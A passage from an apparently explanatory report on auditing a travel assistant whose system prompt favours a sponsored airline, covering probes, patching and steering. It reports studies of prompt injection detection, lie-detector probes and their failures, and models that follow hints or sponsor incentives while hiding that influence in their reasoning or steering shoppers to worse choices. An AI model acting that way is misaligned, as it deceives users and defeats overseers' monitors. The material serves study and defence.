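For the Solvane clause, an auditor would run each of a few thousand flight requests twice, with and without the clause, and keep the pairs in which the run with the clause recommended Solvane. The auditor would label a pair 1 (incentive-driven) if the run without the clause recommended Norrick, and 0 (coincident) if that run also recommended Solvane.

Next, the auditor chooses a layer and a token and saves the activations there from the run with the clause. The last token of the prompt, the end of the chain of thought and the token just before the airline's name are better choices than the words of the clause, where the activations are the same for every request.

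The usual probe is a logistic classifier. Given the saved vector *x*, it computes

*p* = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

where σ turns log-odds into a probability, as before. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* to minimise

−Σ [ *y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*) ] + *λ* Σ *w*ⱼ²

where *y* is the label and the first sum runs over the training examples. The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part keeps the weights small, because a probe with several thousand weights can otherwise fit accidents in a few thousand examples.

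Finally, the auditor tests the probe on requests that weren't in its training data. All versions of a request have to go in the same set, either training or test, or the probe can score well just by recognising the request. The standard metric is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.0.

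Sampling complicates the labels. In the earlier example, the model recommended Solvane in 62% of runs with the clause and 20% without it. If the auditor pairs each Solvane answer with one fresh run without the clause, the label will be 1 four times out of five, so a well-trained probe should output about 0.80 on this request. That is within Tian and Pearl's bounds of 0.68 and 1, but the exact figure depends on pairing the runs independently. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), which trains probes to detect reliance on a hint in multiple-choice questions, avoids single draws by basing the labels on the probability of the hinted answer with and without the hint. The trained probe reads the activations at the answer letter and needs only the run with the hint.

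### Detecting an instruction and detecting its effect

The same activations can serve to train quite different probes.

| Examples labelled 1 | Examples labelled 0 | What the probe detects |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the clause | Prompts without it | The clause is present |
| Recommendations of Solvane | Recommendations of Norrick | Which airline the model favours |
| Incentive-driven recommendations of Solvane | Coincident recommendations of Solvane | The clause changed the answer |

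It is much harder to detect whether a clause changed the answer than to detect the clause itself or see which airline the answer names. A company that can search its own prompts hardly needs a probe to find the clause, and anyone can read the airline's name in the answer.

Most research on reading instructions from activations concerns instructions that attackers plant in documents (prompt injection). Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, compared a model's activations before and after it read outside text:

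Δ = activations(user's task + outside text) − activations(user's task)

They took both sets of activations at the last token, after adding a request for the model to list the tasks it was about to carry out. A logistic probe on Δ separated clean text from text with a planted instruction with an AUROC of at least 0.99 on six models, including for kinds of attack not in its training data.

The probe detected more than a change of topic. In one test, the clean text contained the same questions as the planted instructions, but phrased as ordinary prose ("you may be wondering…"). In one small model, a probe on the earliest layer scored 0.618 on this test, while one on a later layer scored 0.997. But Abdelnabi and colleagues found that a related measure of the change in activations was about the same whether or not the models carried out the planted instructions. The method detects that the model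 has read an instruction, which they present as an advantage because predicting whether an attack will succeed is harder.

The method doesn't carry over directly to the Solvane clause, because it needs a trusted starting point before the suspect text arrives, and the clause comes before the user's request. The auditor would have to run the prompt a second time without the clause and compare the two runs.

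Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained separate probes for the presence of an injection and for its success. Their input was a ratio for each attention head *h*,

*ρ*ₕ = *S*(instructions) / ( *S*(instructions) + *S*(data) )

where *S* is the attention that the last token of the prompt gives to each part. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The presence probe scored a perfect 1.000 on average for all six models. For the other probe, the researchers used only prompts with an injection and labelled whether the model had obeyed it.

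The distinction matters because models ignore many injections. When Qwen3-8B had to classify the sentiment of a text under weakly worded instructions, it ignored 322 of 500 attacks. A filter based on the presence of an injection rejected all 322 anyway. Requiring both probes to fire cut the needless rejections to 12.4%, and 1.6% of all attacks got past the filter and succeeded.

For this model, the presence probe relied on about 10 attention heads and the success probe on 100 to 300, and the two sets of weights were nearly orthogonal. Qin and colleagues conclude that detecting an injection and following it are separate processes in the model. The rejection rates support this better than the near-orthogonality, which is weak evidence because two sparse sets of weights over more than a thousand heads would usually be close to orthogonal by chance.

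Injections are easy to label, because a model that has obeyed an attacker usually produces output that has little to do with the original task. A recommendation of Solvane doesn't show whether the model followed the clause, so labelling it requires paired runs.

### Probing for answers that a hint changed

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used paired runs to train probes on almost exactly the distinction the Lisbon user cares about. Instead of a sponsor, they gave models a hint towards one answer to a multiple-choice question. They used three small open-weight models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. The questions came from four standard sets: MMLU (academic subjects), AQuA (algebra), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA. Each set supplied 3,200 training questions and 800 test questions, except ARC-Challenge, which supplied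 800 and 200.

Each model answered each question without a hint and then with a hint towards each possible answer in turn. There were three kinds of hint.

| Hint | What the model saw |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A sentence saying that an expert indicates the answer is A |
| Consistency | An earlier reply, presented as the model's own, that gave A as the answer |
| Metadata | A tag in the prompt marking A as the correct choice |

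Mirtaheri and Belkin call an answer "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "resistant" if it kept its original answer despite the hint, and "aligned" if it chose the hinted option with and without the hint. Motivated answers correspond to incentive-driven recommendations, and aligned answers to coincident ones. Consistency hints changed the most answers and metadata hints the fewest. The models resisted most often on algebra and switched much more often on common-sense questions. Flight advice, which rarely has one provably right answer, may be closer to the common-sense questions.

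The researchers wanted probes that detect influence not mentioned in the text, so for sycophancy and metadata hints they dropped every answer whose chain of thought contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They compared the probes with a monitor based on GPT-5-nano, which read the hinted prompt, a description of the hint, the whole chain of thought and the answer, then rated from 0 to 1 whether the hint had changed the answer.

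Their main probe was a recursive feature machine, which can learn curved boundaries that a logistic probe misses. It makes predictions from the labels of similar training examples, with similarity defined as

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = exp( −√( (*x* − *x*′)ᵀ *M* (*x* − *x*′) ) / *L* )

where *L* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance and the matrix *M* sets how much each direction in the activations counts. After fitting a predictor *f*, the procedure replaces *M* with the average of ∇*f*(*x*)∇*f*(*x*)ᵀ over the training examples. This gives more weight to directions along which the prediction changes quickly. The researchers repeated these steps ten times. The resulting probes generally beat linear ones, although linear probes did better on Llama at the end of the chain of thought.

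In a preliminary experiment, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to recover which answer the hint had pointed to. At the end of the chain of thought, the probes were more than 86% accurate for Qwen and Gemma in every setting, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing. They were less accurate for Llama but still well above chance.

The probe's accuracy stayed high even when the model was about to give an answer other than the hinted one, so the probe wasn't just recovering the hint from the upcoming answer. The activations carried information about the hint even when the model didn't follow it. A probe that detects "the hint favours B" will therefore fire whether or not the hint worked.

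For Qwen on MMLU with an expert's hint, probe accuracy was 99% at the start of the chain of thought, fell close to chance in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end. An auditor who probed only the middle of the reasoning might wrongly conclude that the model had lost track of the hint.

The main test was whether the probes could separate motivated from aligned answers. Using activations from the end of the chain of thought, they scored well above the monitor for Qwen and Gemma, and slightly above it for Llama. In one example, Qwen answered A without a hint but B with a metadata hint, and defended B in its reasoning without mentioning the hint. The monitor missed the influence, while the probe gave it a score of 0.954.

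With activations from before the chain of thought, the probes did about as well as the monitor, which had read all the reasoning. In a harder version of this early test, the probes had to distinguish motivated answers from both aligned and resistant ones, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 across models, question sets and hint types. The probes can therefore partly predict whether a hint will sway the model before it has written anything, but not reliably enough to judge a single answer.

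Two features of the experiment may make the probes look better than they are. The text monitor, GPT-5-nano, is a small model, and a stronger one might have found more in the text. The labels are also related to whether the hint is correct, because a model that usually answers correctly without help will mostly be aligned when the hint is right and motivated when it is wrong. A probe could therefore score well by detecting that the model chose an answer its activations otherwise mark as wrong. That signal would be useful in an exam, but flight recommendations have no answer key, and the Solvane flight is a legitimate choice for someone who values punctuality. Mirtaheri and Belkin point out that models may process correct hints differently from misleading ones.

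### Hints of another kind

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained and tested each probe on the same combination of model, question set and hint type. Their scores therefore don't show whether a probe trained on an expert's hints would detect the influence of a metadata tag, let alone of a sponsorship clause.

*Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal* tests whether probes trained on one kind of hint work on others. It is an informal write-up, with a warning that it was rushed and may overstate its results. It uses Young's data on six kinds of hint to train logistic probes on OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.845 on the kind of hint they were trained on and 0.745 on other kinds. Transfer was best, mostly between 0.8 and 0.9, among hints that cited a professor, the model's own earlier answer, a metadata tag or an automated grader.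 Probes trained on a hint that only moved the target answer to the top of the list scored between 0.28 and 0.65 on the other kinds. The write-up suggests that the probes detect persuasion by authority rather than influence in general. A sponsorship clause is an instruction to favour something, and nobody knows whether it would resemble the hints that transferred well.

These scores are also for an easier task than Mirtaheri and Belkin's. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the probes had to separate all answers the hint had changed from all answers it hadn't. A program that checked whether the final answer matched the hint would get most of the labels right without using activations. The equivalent task for Solvane is distinguishing recommendations of Solvane from recommendations of Norrick.

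This shortcut isn't available to a probe that reads activations before any reasoning, and such a probe scored 0.849. But it may have detected hard questions, on which a model is more easily swayed. The write-up proposes checking whether activations from the run without the hint predict the label equally well, which would mean the probe is detecting difficulty. This is a good test, but the author had not yet run it. The early probe was also nearly useless at the end of the reasoning, where it scored 0.563, so an auditor can't rely on a probe trained at one point in the text to work at another.

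### Lie detectors

An auditor without paired runs might try a ready-made deception probe, such as the well-known one from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model receives an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by the same true statement in both cases. A logistic probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The training leaves out the statement's last five tokens so that the probe can't simply check whether the statement is true. The probe scored above 0.96 on tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation, but it also flagged some honest responses.

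Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 variants of the probe on Gemma 2 9B and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. With the original wording, the probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, on a test in which models under pressure contradict facts they otherwise state correctly. Changing the wording to describe dishonesty under pressure raised the score to 0.697. A company could train a probe using instructions about commercial pressure, but it would still need labelled examples of sponsored recommendations to test whether it worked.

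The more basic problem is that a model can make a biased recommendation without saying anything it represents as false. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots rarely stated falsehoods about the books they were promoting, and Wu and colleagues detected none about the flights. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a simulated shopping assistant asks the customer a question before recommending a product. The assistant recommended the sponsored product in 40% of cases after a neutral question and in 70% after a question aimed at steering the choice. The steering left the customer worse off in 12 of 40 cases and better off in none, yet every recommendation fitted the customer's budget. A judge examined 20 conversations with the steering question and found that every recommendation was consistent with what the customer had said, but that the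 assistant never covered the trade-offs.

Such probes may be even less able to detect a trained-in bias. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports detection rates of 96–100% for a model that lies, but as its title indicates, the probes miss a "fanatic". A model trained only on praise for Solvane might represent the praise as true.

A deception probe can even rate true answers as more deceptive than false ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Goldowsky-Dill's original probe scored 0.862 on Llama 3.3 70B when true answers were given under an ordinary system prompt and false answers under the character's prompt. But in that test, the system prompt alone reveals which answers are false. When both kinds of answer were given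 under the character's prompt, the score fell to 0.438.

They traced part of the failure to the probe scoring compliance with instructions as honesty. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. It then "answered" either (13), which is true but breaks the formatting rule, or [11], which is false but follows it. Goldowsky-Dill's probe scored 0.170 on such items, so it usually rated the false answer as more honest. The Solvane clause is also an instruction, and recommending Solvane follows it. A probe with this flaw would rate the biased recommendation as more honest than the recommendation of Norrick.

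Changing the training data can fix some of this. Von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the model was told to answer falsely, and labelled the true answer as true and the false answer as false. Their new probe scored 0.976 with the character's prompt held fixed and 1.000 on the compliance test.

### What else a probe can learn

All these failures arise because probes learn whatever separates the training examples, which is the main objection to them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows this with responses that make no claims that could be lies. Probes could still distinguish responses given under honest instructions from those given under deceptive ones, so a high score on that task doesn't prove that a probe detects lies.

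Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, makes the objection precise for a simple kind of probe meant to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers build it by subtracting the average activations on prompts that look like ordinary use from those on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs, and used the same task text in every pair. For three pairs that differed only in the ordinary-use wording, the correlations between model size and probe score were +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. A researcher could therefore find that larger models are either more aware or less aware of being tested, depending on the wording they chose.

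The probe's direction in activation space also changed with the wording. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37. Model identity accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

Noël uses a formula from psychological measurement to work out what would help. The reliability of a comparison between models, with *k* wordings and *n* sets of test items, is

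*Eρ*² = *σ*²ₘ / ( *σ*²ₘ + *σ*²ₘw / *k* + *σ*²ₘᵢ / *n* + *σ*²ᵣ / *kn* )

where *σ*²ₘ is the variance between models and the other terms are the variances from models reacting differently to particular wordings, to particular items, and to everything else. With one wording and one set of items, reliability was 0.018. Adding unlimited items would raise it to only 0.021, whereas adding unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. On a generous assumption about how much models really differ, about nine wordings would bring it to the conventional standard of 0.80.

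Noël's study compares models, so its numbers don't apply directly to an auditor with one model. But the auditor faces the same choice, because "where possible, recommend our partner" is one of many ways to write a sponsorship clause. A probe trained on that sentence alone might stop working when the company rewords it.

Noël also found that a classifier that only counted words could separate the test prompts from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993. When he scrambled the labels used to build the probe, the resulting meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Both checks take little effort, and an auditor should run them before trusting any probe.

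Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a similar weakness in probes on six open-weight models acting as agents. Seven simple statistics, such as how far the conversation had progressed and how long the latest document was, were enough to detect injections with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model at all. Standard probes also flagged a median of 80% of "clean twins", which are the same moments in the same tasks without the injection, and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a probe separated injections from clean pages almost perfectly but scored 0.489 at telling a real injection from a scrambled one.

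Kale and Vishwanath fixed much of the problem by adding clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data. False alarms fell from 80% to 17% on the twins and from 98% to 11% on the look-alikes, while the probe still flagged 96% of plain-text attacks. In applications not in the training data, false alarms also stayed low, but the probe caught only 58% of plain-text attacks at the same threshold. The training labels record whether the model had read an injection, not whether it followed it, so the added examples make the probe more reliable at detecting that an injection is present but don't show whether it influenced the model.

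The auditor of the Solvane clause can adapt these controls.

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Keep the clause in every example, driven or coincident | The probe detects the clause's presence |
| Train on several wordings and test on others | The probe works for only one sentence |
| Train a classifier on the text alone, including the fares and the budget | The probe adds nothing to what anyone could read |
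| Use activations from the run without the clause | The probe detects requests that are easy to sway |
| Scramble the labels and train again | The score comes from chance or from choosing the best of many layers |

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses a stricter control to keep the probe from detecting the hint's presence rather than its influence. It deletes the hint from the context and feeds the question and the finished reasoning back through the model before recording activations. These activations are no longer the ones that produced the answer, so the probe can only detect influence that left traces in the written reasoning.

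In the Lisbon case, a probe's most likely shortcut is the fares. Recommendations of Solvane are mostly incentive-driven when it costs twice as much as Norrick and mostly coincident when it is cheaper, so a probe could score well using the price difference alone. Its flags would still be useful, but anyone could compute them from the fares, and they would reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer. To show that activations add something, the probe has to outperform the text classifier on requests with similar fares and budgets. Even then, it might be reading information that the model doesn't use, and ruling that out requires changing the activations.

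### How many flags are right

Suppose a probe passes these checks, detects 80% of incentive-driven answers and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. The share of its flags that are right depends on *π*, the share of answers that are incentive-driven to begin with:

share of flags that are right = 0.80*π* / ( 0.80*π* + 0.05(1 − *π*) )

If 2% of a company's million daily answers (20,000) are incentive-driven, the probe correctly flags 16,000 of them. It also flags 49,000 of the other 980,000 answers, so only about 25% of its flags are right. If the company applies the probe only to recommendations of Solvane, of which perhaps 68% needed the clause, about 97% of the flags are right. The table adds two rates from Young's experiments, in which hints changed 20.2% of answers for the least susceptible model and 44.6% for the most susceptible.

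| Incentive-driven answers | Flags that are right | Unflagged answers that are incentive-driven anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 20.2% | 80% | 5% |
| 44.6% | 93% | 14% |
| 68% | 97% | 31% |

When incentive-driven answers are common, a flag is trustworthy, but there would still be a 31% chance that the clause had caused an unflagged Solvane recommendation.

A detection rate of 80% with 5% false alarms is also optimistic. It corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96 if the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes scored 0.65 to 0.82 before the chain of thought. Under the same assumption, they would catch only 14% to 36% of the changed answers at 5% false alarms. If 2% of answers were incentive-driven, 5% to 13% of the flags would be correct.

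The company can use an imperfect probe to decide which answers to check with paired runs. In the example with a million answers, it would check only the 65,000 flagged ones, which cuts reruns by more than 90%. The number of flags depends heavily on the probe's threshold. Kale and Vishwanath estimated that if 1% of documents contained attacks, the standard probe at its default setting would send 315,000 of every million documents for a second check. At most 3% of those could be real attacks. Their improved probe would send 74,000.

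An imperfect probe can also estimate how common incentive-driven answers are, even when its individual flags are unreliable. If it flags a share *f* of all answers, then

*π* = (*f* − 0.05) / 0.75

and 6.5% flagged implies that 2% are incentive-driven. The estimate is fragile at such low rates. If the true false-alarm rate were 6%, the same 6.5% would imply a rate of only 0.7%. False-alarm rates can easily shift that much when a company changes its prompt or its customers ask about new destinations, so the auditor would need fresh paired runs to keep the estimate honest.

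A search found no probes that had been tested on sponsored recommendations. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, because Maier and colleagues have released their data and scripts for ten open-weight models that recommend sponsored flights. Researchers would have to add runs without the sponsorship clause, label which recommendations depended on the clause, and test the probes on airlines, fares and wordings that were not in the probes' training data.

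## Changing activations to test what caused the answer

An auditor can test whether a model uses the information that a probe reads by changing only the activations that carry it and checking whether the recommendation changes. A probe finds only a correlation, but this test supports a causal claim because the auditor decides when to make the change, as with deleting the clause.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, found that models carry information about a system prompt even at layers where it has little effect on the output. They gave 17 open-weight models 20 system prompts of five kinds, including personas, formatting rules and safety rules. In the 14 smaller models, a linear probe could identify the kind of prompt at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%, against 21% for guessing. They then gave the models coding questions and replaced the activations at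 some layers with those from a run without a system prompt. In the three largest models, replacing activations at the five layers where the prompt had altered them most changed the share of output lines that looked like code by more than 42 percentage points, compared with less than 3 points for the five least altered layers.

Part of that contrast is unavoidable, because swapping activations that barely differ can hardly change anything. Usama and Chang also found that safety rules altered few layers, and concluded that models "see" such rules without deeply acting on them. But their replacement test measured only code formatting. A small change in activations may be enough for a sponsorship clause to make the model favor one airline's name over another's.

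### Copying activations between two runs

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that an auditor could apply to the Lisbon request as follows:

1. Write two prompts that differ only in the sponsorship clause. The prompt without the clause has a neutral sentence of the same number of tokens in its place, so that every later token has the same position in both runs.
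2. Run the model with the clause and save its activations.
3. Run the model without the clause, but overwrite the vector at one layer and one token with the saved one.
4. Compare the scores for "Solvane" and "Norrick" at the point where the model names an airline.
5. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

At a temperature of 1, the difference between the two scores is the log-odds of Solvane against Norrick. In the earlier example, Solvane's probability was 62% with the clause and 20% without it, which gives log-odds of 0.49 and −1.39. Suppose that one patch raises the probability in the run without the clause to 45%, or log-odds of −0.20. The share of the clause's effect that this patch restores is

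*R* = (patched − without) / (with − without) = (−0.20 + 1.39) / (0.49 + 1.39) = 0.63.

*Test, then Route* (2026) uses this measure, but counts a patch as flipping the answer only if the two possible answers still have at least 30% of the probability between them. Without this threshold, a patch that made the model produce gibberish could appear to change the airline recommendation.

Here are some invented values of *R* for the whole sweep.

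| Tokens patched | Before the first layer | Middle layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clause | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| The user's budget sentence | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Solvane's line in the search results | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Last token before the airline's name | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The outer columns would look the same for any model. Before the first layer, patching the clause's tokens just puts the clause back, and all the other tokens are identical in both runs. After the last layer, only the last token's vector affects which word comes next. The middle column is the informative one. Here, about half of the effect passes through the line that lists Solvane's flight, as it might if the clause led the model to mark that flight as the one to choose. Attribution graphs, which hold attention fixed, could miss this route. (The shares in a column need not add up to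 1, because the routes can interact.)

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with whole vectors, as in this table, and then moving to smaller parts such as single attention heads. Path patching is a more precise version in which the copied activations reach only one chosen later component. The auditor could use it to check whether Solvane's line affects the last token directly or through another token.

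Researchers have applied patching to instructions, but the studies cited here did not include a sponsorship clause. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) patches one layer at a time between prompts that differ only in the instruction, to find where the instruction begins to determine the answer. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does something similar for personas set in the system prompt.

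Patching can trace only what differs between the two prompts. If the auditor compared a clause favouring Solvane with the same clause favouring Norrick, the sweep would find where the model represents the partner's name. It would miss whatever makes the model favour partners, because that is active in both runs.

Comparing two names would also miss a slanted remark about Norrick's baggage rules in the Lisbon case. *Weight Patching* (2026) warns that scores for single tokens are often too narrow for studying how models follow instructions. As with attribution, the clause may also have shaped any reasoning the model wrote before the name, so the auditor would have to patch from the start of the reasoning and let the model write many new answers.

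### Restoring an effect and removing it

The auditor can also copy in the opposite direction, from the run without the clause into the run with it. Suppose that patching the same vector this way lowers Solvane's probability from 62% to 50%, so its log-odds fall from 0.49 to 0. That removes 26% of the 1.88 effect, whereas patching in the first direction restored 63%.

These results are compatible. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring an effect tests whether some activations are sufficient to produce it, while removing it tests whether they are necessary. Suppose the clause affects the recommendation by two routes, drawing attention to Solvane's flight and reducing the weight the model gives to price. The results of patching one route then depend on how the two combine.

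| How the routes combine | One route added to the run without the clause | One route removed from the run with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Solvane | Solvane |
| Both are needed | Norrick | Norrick |

The auditor needs both removal and restoration tests to interpret a null result. Removing one route at a time misses redundant routes, just as deleting one sentence at a time misses redundant sentences, and restoring one route at a time misses routes that only work together. Removal addresses the user's question more directly, because it starts from the run that produced her answer.

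A patch should also change the answer only when it should. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tests whether models act on information they have about a constraint. It copies activations from a prompt that spells out the constraint into one where the constraint applies but the model may overlook it. To pass, the patch has to raise the log-odds of the right answer by more than 1 when the constraint applies, and move them by no more than 1 when the researchers have removed the constraint. An auditor could run the same test on the words "tight budget". If a patch from a prompt that spells out the budget moves the model to Norrick only for customers with a tight budget, the model had probably given those words too little weight.

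### Backup pathways

Removing part of a model can also change what other parts do. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model, completing the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help write "Mary", whose score leads that of "John" by 2.57. Disabling all three reduces the lead by only 0.28, though it would be expected to remove most of it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to eight backup heads that compensate for the loss. Disabling the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

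An auditor who disabled only the three main heads might have dismissed them as minor. Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring each head's effect twice, once with the main heads working and once with them disabled, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. On this task, the ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, versus 0.665 for the best attribution method that used only the intact model. The method needs a set of main heads to start from, so it can't find a pathway when the auditor has no idea where to look.

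*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes that such heads are dormant until something fails. It argues that seven heads on this task are counterweights that push against the answer even in the normal run, and push less when the main heads stop working. On either account, the effect of disabling one component can greatly understate what it contributes. So for the Solvane clause, a large drop after removing a component is good evidence that the component matters, but a small drop shows little until the auditor has checked whether other components compensated.

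### Building a sponsor direction

Patching copies everything in a vector, including information that has nothing to do with sponsorship. Steering changes the activations along a single direction, which the auditor can compute from many pairs of prompts:

*v* = average over requests of [ *h*(with clause) − *h*(without clause) ]

Here *h* is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token. Whatever varies from request to request tends to cancel out, leaving what the clause adds every time. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) builds a direction this way from prompts with and without a user's wrong suggestion. It uses a separate set of questions to choose the layer and the strength, which can be negative, so the data determine whether to add or subtract the direction.

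The auditor can then change *h* in one of three ways. Here *u* is *v* scaled to a length of 1, and *u*·*h* is how far *h* extends along *u*.

| Intervention | New vector | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Add the direction | *h* + *αv* | Try to produce the bias at strength *α* |
| Project it out | *h* − (*u*·*h*) *u* | Remove everything along the direction |
| Reset it | *h* + (*m* − *u*·*h*) *u* | Return the component to its usual level *m* without the clause |

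Projecting out a component can remove more than the clause added. If the component averages 5 with the clause and 2 without it, projecting it out sets it to 0, which may be unusual for any flight request. Resetting it to 2 comes closer to undoing the clause's effect. The auditor should also vary the strength of the intervention, because a real effect usually grows steadily over some range before the text becomes incoherent.

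Like a probe, the direction can pick up any difference between the two sets of prompts. If Solvane is the partner in every training prompt, the direction may represent Solvane rather than sponsorship, so the auditor should rotate the sponsors. The auditor should also vary the order of the flights, because a direction built from prompts that always list the sponsor first could be a direction for choosing the first flight. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found evidence of a similar problem. Steering vectors had a strong average effect with the original answer labels and an effect of about zero when the labels were reversed, which suggests that the vectors had partly picked up the labels.

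### What would count as evidence

Suppose the auditor removes the sponsor direction from the model's activations on new requests. If the clause then had less effect on the recommendations, that would be good evidence that the direction carried the clause's influence.

| Run | Solvane recommended |
|---|---|
| With the clause | 62% |
| Without the clause | 20% |
| With the clause, sponsor direction removed | 23% |
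| With the clause, random changes of equal size | 57–65% |
| Without the clause, sponsor direction removed | 19% |

Removing the direction eliminates 39 of the 42 percentage points the clause added. By Tian and Pearl's lower bound, at least 63% of the Solvane recommendations made with the clause would not have been made without that direction. The last row matters because removing a direction that simply promoted Solvane would also lower the rate when no clause was present.

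The usual control is to make random changes, and the auditor needs many of them. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered stories towards or away from social events and found that a single random direction lowered the rate of such events by 6.6 and 7.8 points at the two highest strengths. The intended directions moved the rate by up to 34 points relative to the random one. A sponsor direction with no special effect would have a 1 in 21 chance of showing a larger effect than all of 20 random directions, and a 1 in 100 chance with 99.

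The random change also has to be the same size as the real one. A random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given activation vector, so projecting it out removes almost nothing. The auditor should move the vector along the random direction as far as the real intervention moved it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also matches how much each direction disrupts the model's predictions on unrelated text. The real directions produced an average gain of 0.124 in the intended behaviour, while random directions of equal length, directions built from shuffled labels and directions of equal disruption all produced gains near zero. This shows that the effect was specific to the real directions, though the paper notes that they need not be the only way the model represents the behaviour.

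Unrelated answers should stay the same. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) gives examples where steering also changed a reply's emotional tone, its use of evidence and how personal it was. For the travel assistant, the auditor could check whether answers about lost luggage and visa rules change, and whether the model still compares fares correctly.

Varying the user's budget makes the test more demanding. In the earlier example, among customers who mentioned no budget, the model recommended Solvane to 50% without the clause and 80% with it. Removing the sponsor direction should bring the 80% back to about 50%. If it falls to 15%, the direction probably affects how much weight the model gives to price, and removing it has made the model recommend the cheap flight to nearly everyone. That intervention could still produce a rate close to 20% among customers on a tight budget, so an auditor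 who tested only them could mistake it for a success.

When the incentive is a clause in the prompt, changing activations mostly explains an effect that paired runs with and without the clause can measure more simply. A sponsor direction could be more valuable if it also worked on a model with the incentive in its weights, but none of the studies here tested that.

### Steering between the operator and the user

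The closest published experiments concern open conflicts between a system prompt and a user. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as responding in JSON or in plain prose. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts, although it could follow nearly all of the instructions when there was no conflict.

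A probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt predicted which side the model would take with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. A classifier given only which instructions were in conflict and how they were worded scored 0.80. The activations therefore contained information about the outcome that was not in the classifier's inputs, even though the model nearly always sided with the user.

The researchers then steered the model on four of the conflicts. They trained a separate probe for each conflict at layer 12, averaged the four probe directions and added the average to the model's activations. The share of coherent answers that followed the system prompt rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. No single conflict's direction raised the share nearly as much, and the average had almost no effect in two of the eight test conditions.

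The word "coherent" matters in that result because, under another setting, 27.6% of answers appeared to follow the system prompt, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. An auditor who only counted mentions of "Solvane" could be misled in the same way.

An earlier attempt, *Who is In Charge?* (2025), also changed how well a model followed conflicting instructions, but the effects did not match the system prompt's role and somewhat resembled those of random perturbations. Balp-Straffon and colleagues got a much larger effect, but only for one model and for rules of format and style. They leave open whether the result would hold for conflicts of meaning. The Solvane clause creates a less direct conflict than their instructions do, because "where possible" lets the model partly follow both the clause and the user's budget.

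### Directions that detect and directions that steer

The direction that best predicted the winner in those conflicts worked poorly for steering. It raised compliance with the system prompt only from 13.2% to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. An auditor who trains a good probe for incentive-driven answers could run into the same problem when testing it by removing its direction.

The best direction for detecting the clause can be a poor one for steering the model. Suppose the clause shifts one number in the activations by 3 and another by 1, and the two numbers vary between requests with standard deviations of 5 and 0.5. The best linear probe weights each number by its shift divided by its variance, which gives 3/25 = 0.12 and 1/0.25 = 4, so it relies almost entirely on the second, less noisy number. If the model uses the first number to choose an airline, steering along the probe's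 direction will do very little. Steering along the difference of means, (3, 1), would work much better.

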